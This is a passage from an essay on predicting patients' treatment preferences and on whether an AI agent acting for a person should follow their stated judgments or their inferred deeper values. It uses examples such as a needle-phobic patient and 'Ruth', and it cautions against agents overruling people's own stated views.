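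The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler have described two ways to use a prediction as a default. A weak default would be followed unless the surrogate objected, and a strong default would be followed unless there were compelling reasons to think it contradicted the patient's values. An accuracy of about 70% seems too low for a strong default. It may be too low even for a weak one in a case like S's, where the family is already divided and withdrawing treatment is irreversible.

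### What a person would choose and what they would endorse

All these accuracy figures measure how well predictions match what people say they would choose, which may not be the right target. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what a patient would have decided from the moral claim that doctors should act on that decision. The bioethicist Ben Schwan has asked whether a predictor should predict the choice the patient would actually make or the one that best fits the patient's values.

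Earp and colleagues prefer the second. Their example is an unconscious patient whose morbid fear of needles had always kept them from agreeing to a drip. They think doctors shouldn't use that fear as a reason to withhold drugs the patient needs. Ashkinaze and colleagues draw a similar line between deep values and shallow preferences, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. The patient wants to avoid the needle but may also want to be free of that desire.

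An AI that copied people's judgments in each domain would also copy their mistakes. For example, Bartels's students with protected values clearly preferred causing a smaller loss to allowing a larger one only when they saw the two options side by side. If they stood by that preference, an AI that had learned only from judgments made without the comparison would serve them badly.

But people can resolve a conflict between their judgments in more than one way. Suppose Ruth's views on kidneys and woods seemed inconsistent. She might decide to protect the wood, or that hospitals should count years of life after all. An agent that made this decision for her would be choosing her principles rather than discovering them. She might also deny that her views conflict, because nobody has a prior claim to the wood, or because she agrees with Walzer that different goods call for different rules. In that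 case, she already endorses her separate judgments on reflection.

Predictions about what a person would conclude on reflection are also much harder to check. Researchers can compare a predicted choice with a person's real answer, but someone who never thought a question through has no considered answer to compare. An agent allowed to overrule what people say in the name of their deeper values could justify almost anything, and those people would have trouble proving it wrong.

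While Ruth can still talk, her agent can point out the apparent conflict and ask what she thinks, rather than settle it for her. It can follow her judgment about the wood until she changes it. Her general principles are most useful where she hasn't made a judgment.

When a patient can't talk, a lot depends on whether they ever rejected the judgment themselves. If the patient who fears needles had told a doctor that the fear was ridiculous and asked for help overcoming it, giving the drip follows the patient's own view. But if they had refused needles for forty years and never called it a weakness, the idea that they would have wanted the drip on reflection comes from the doctor.
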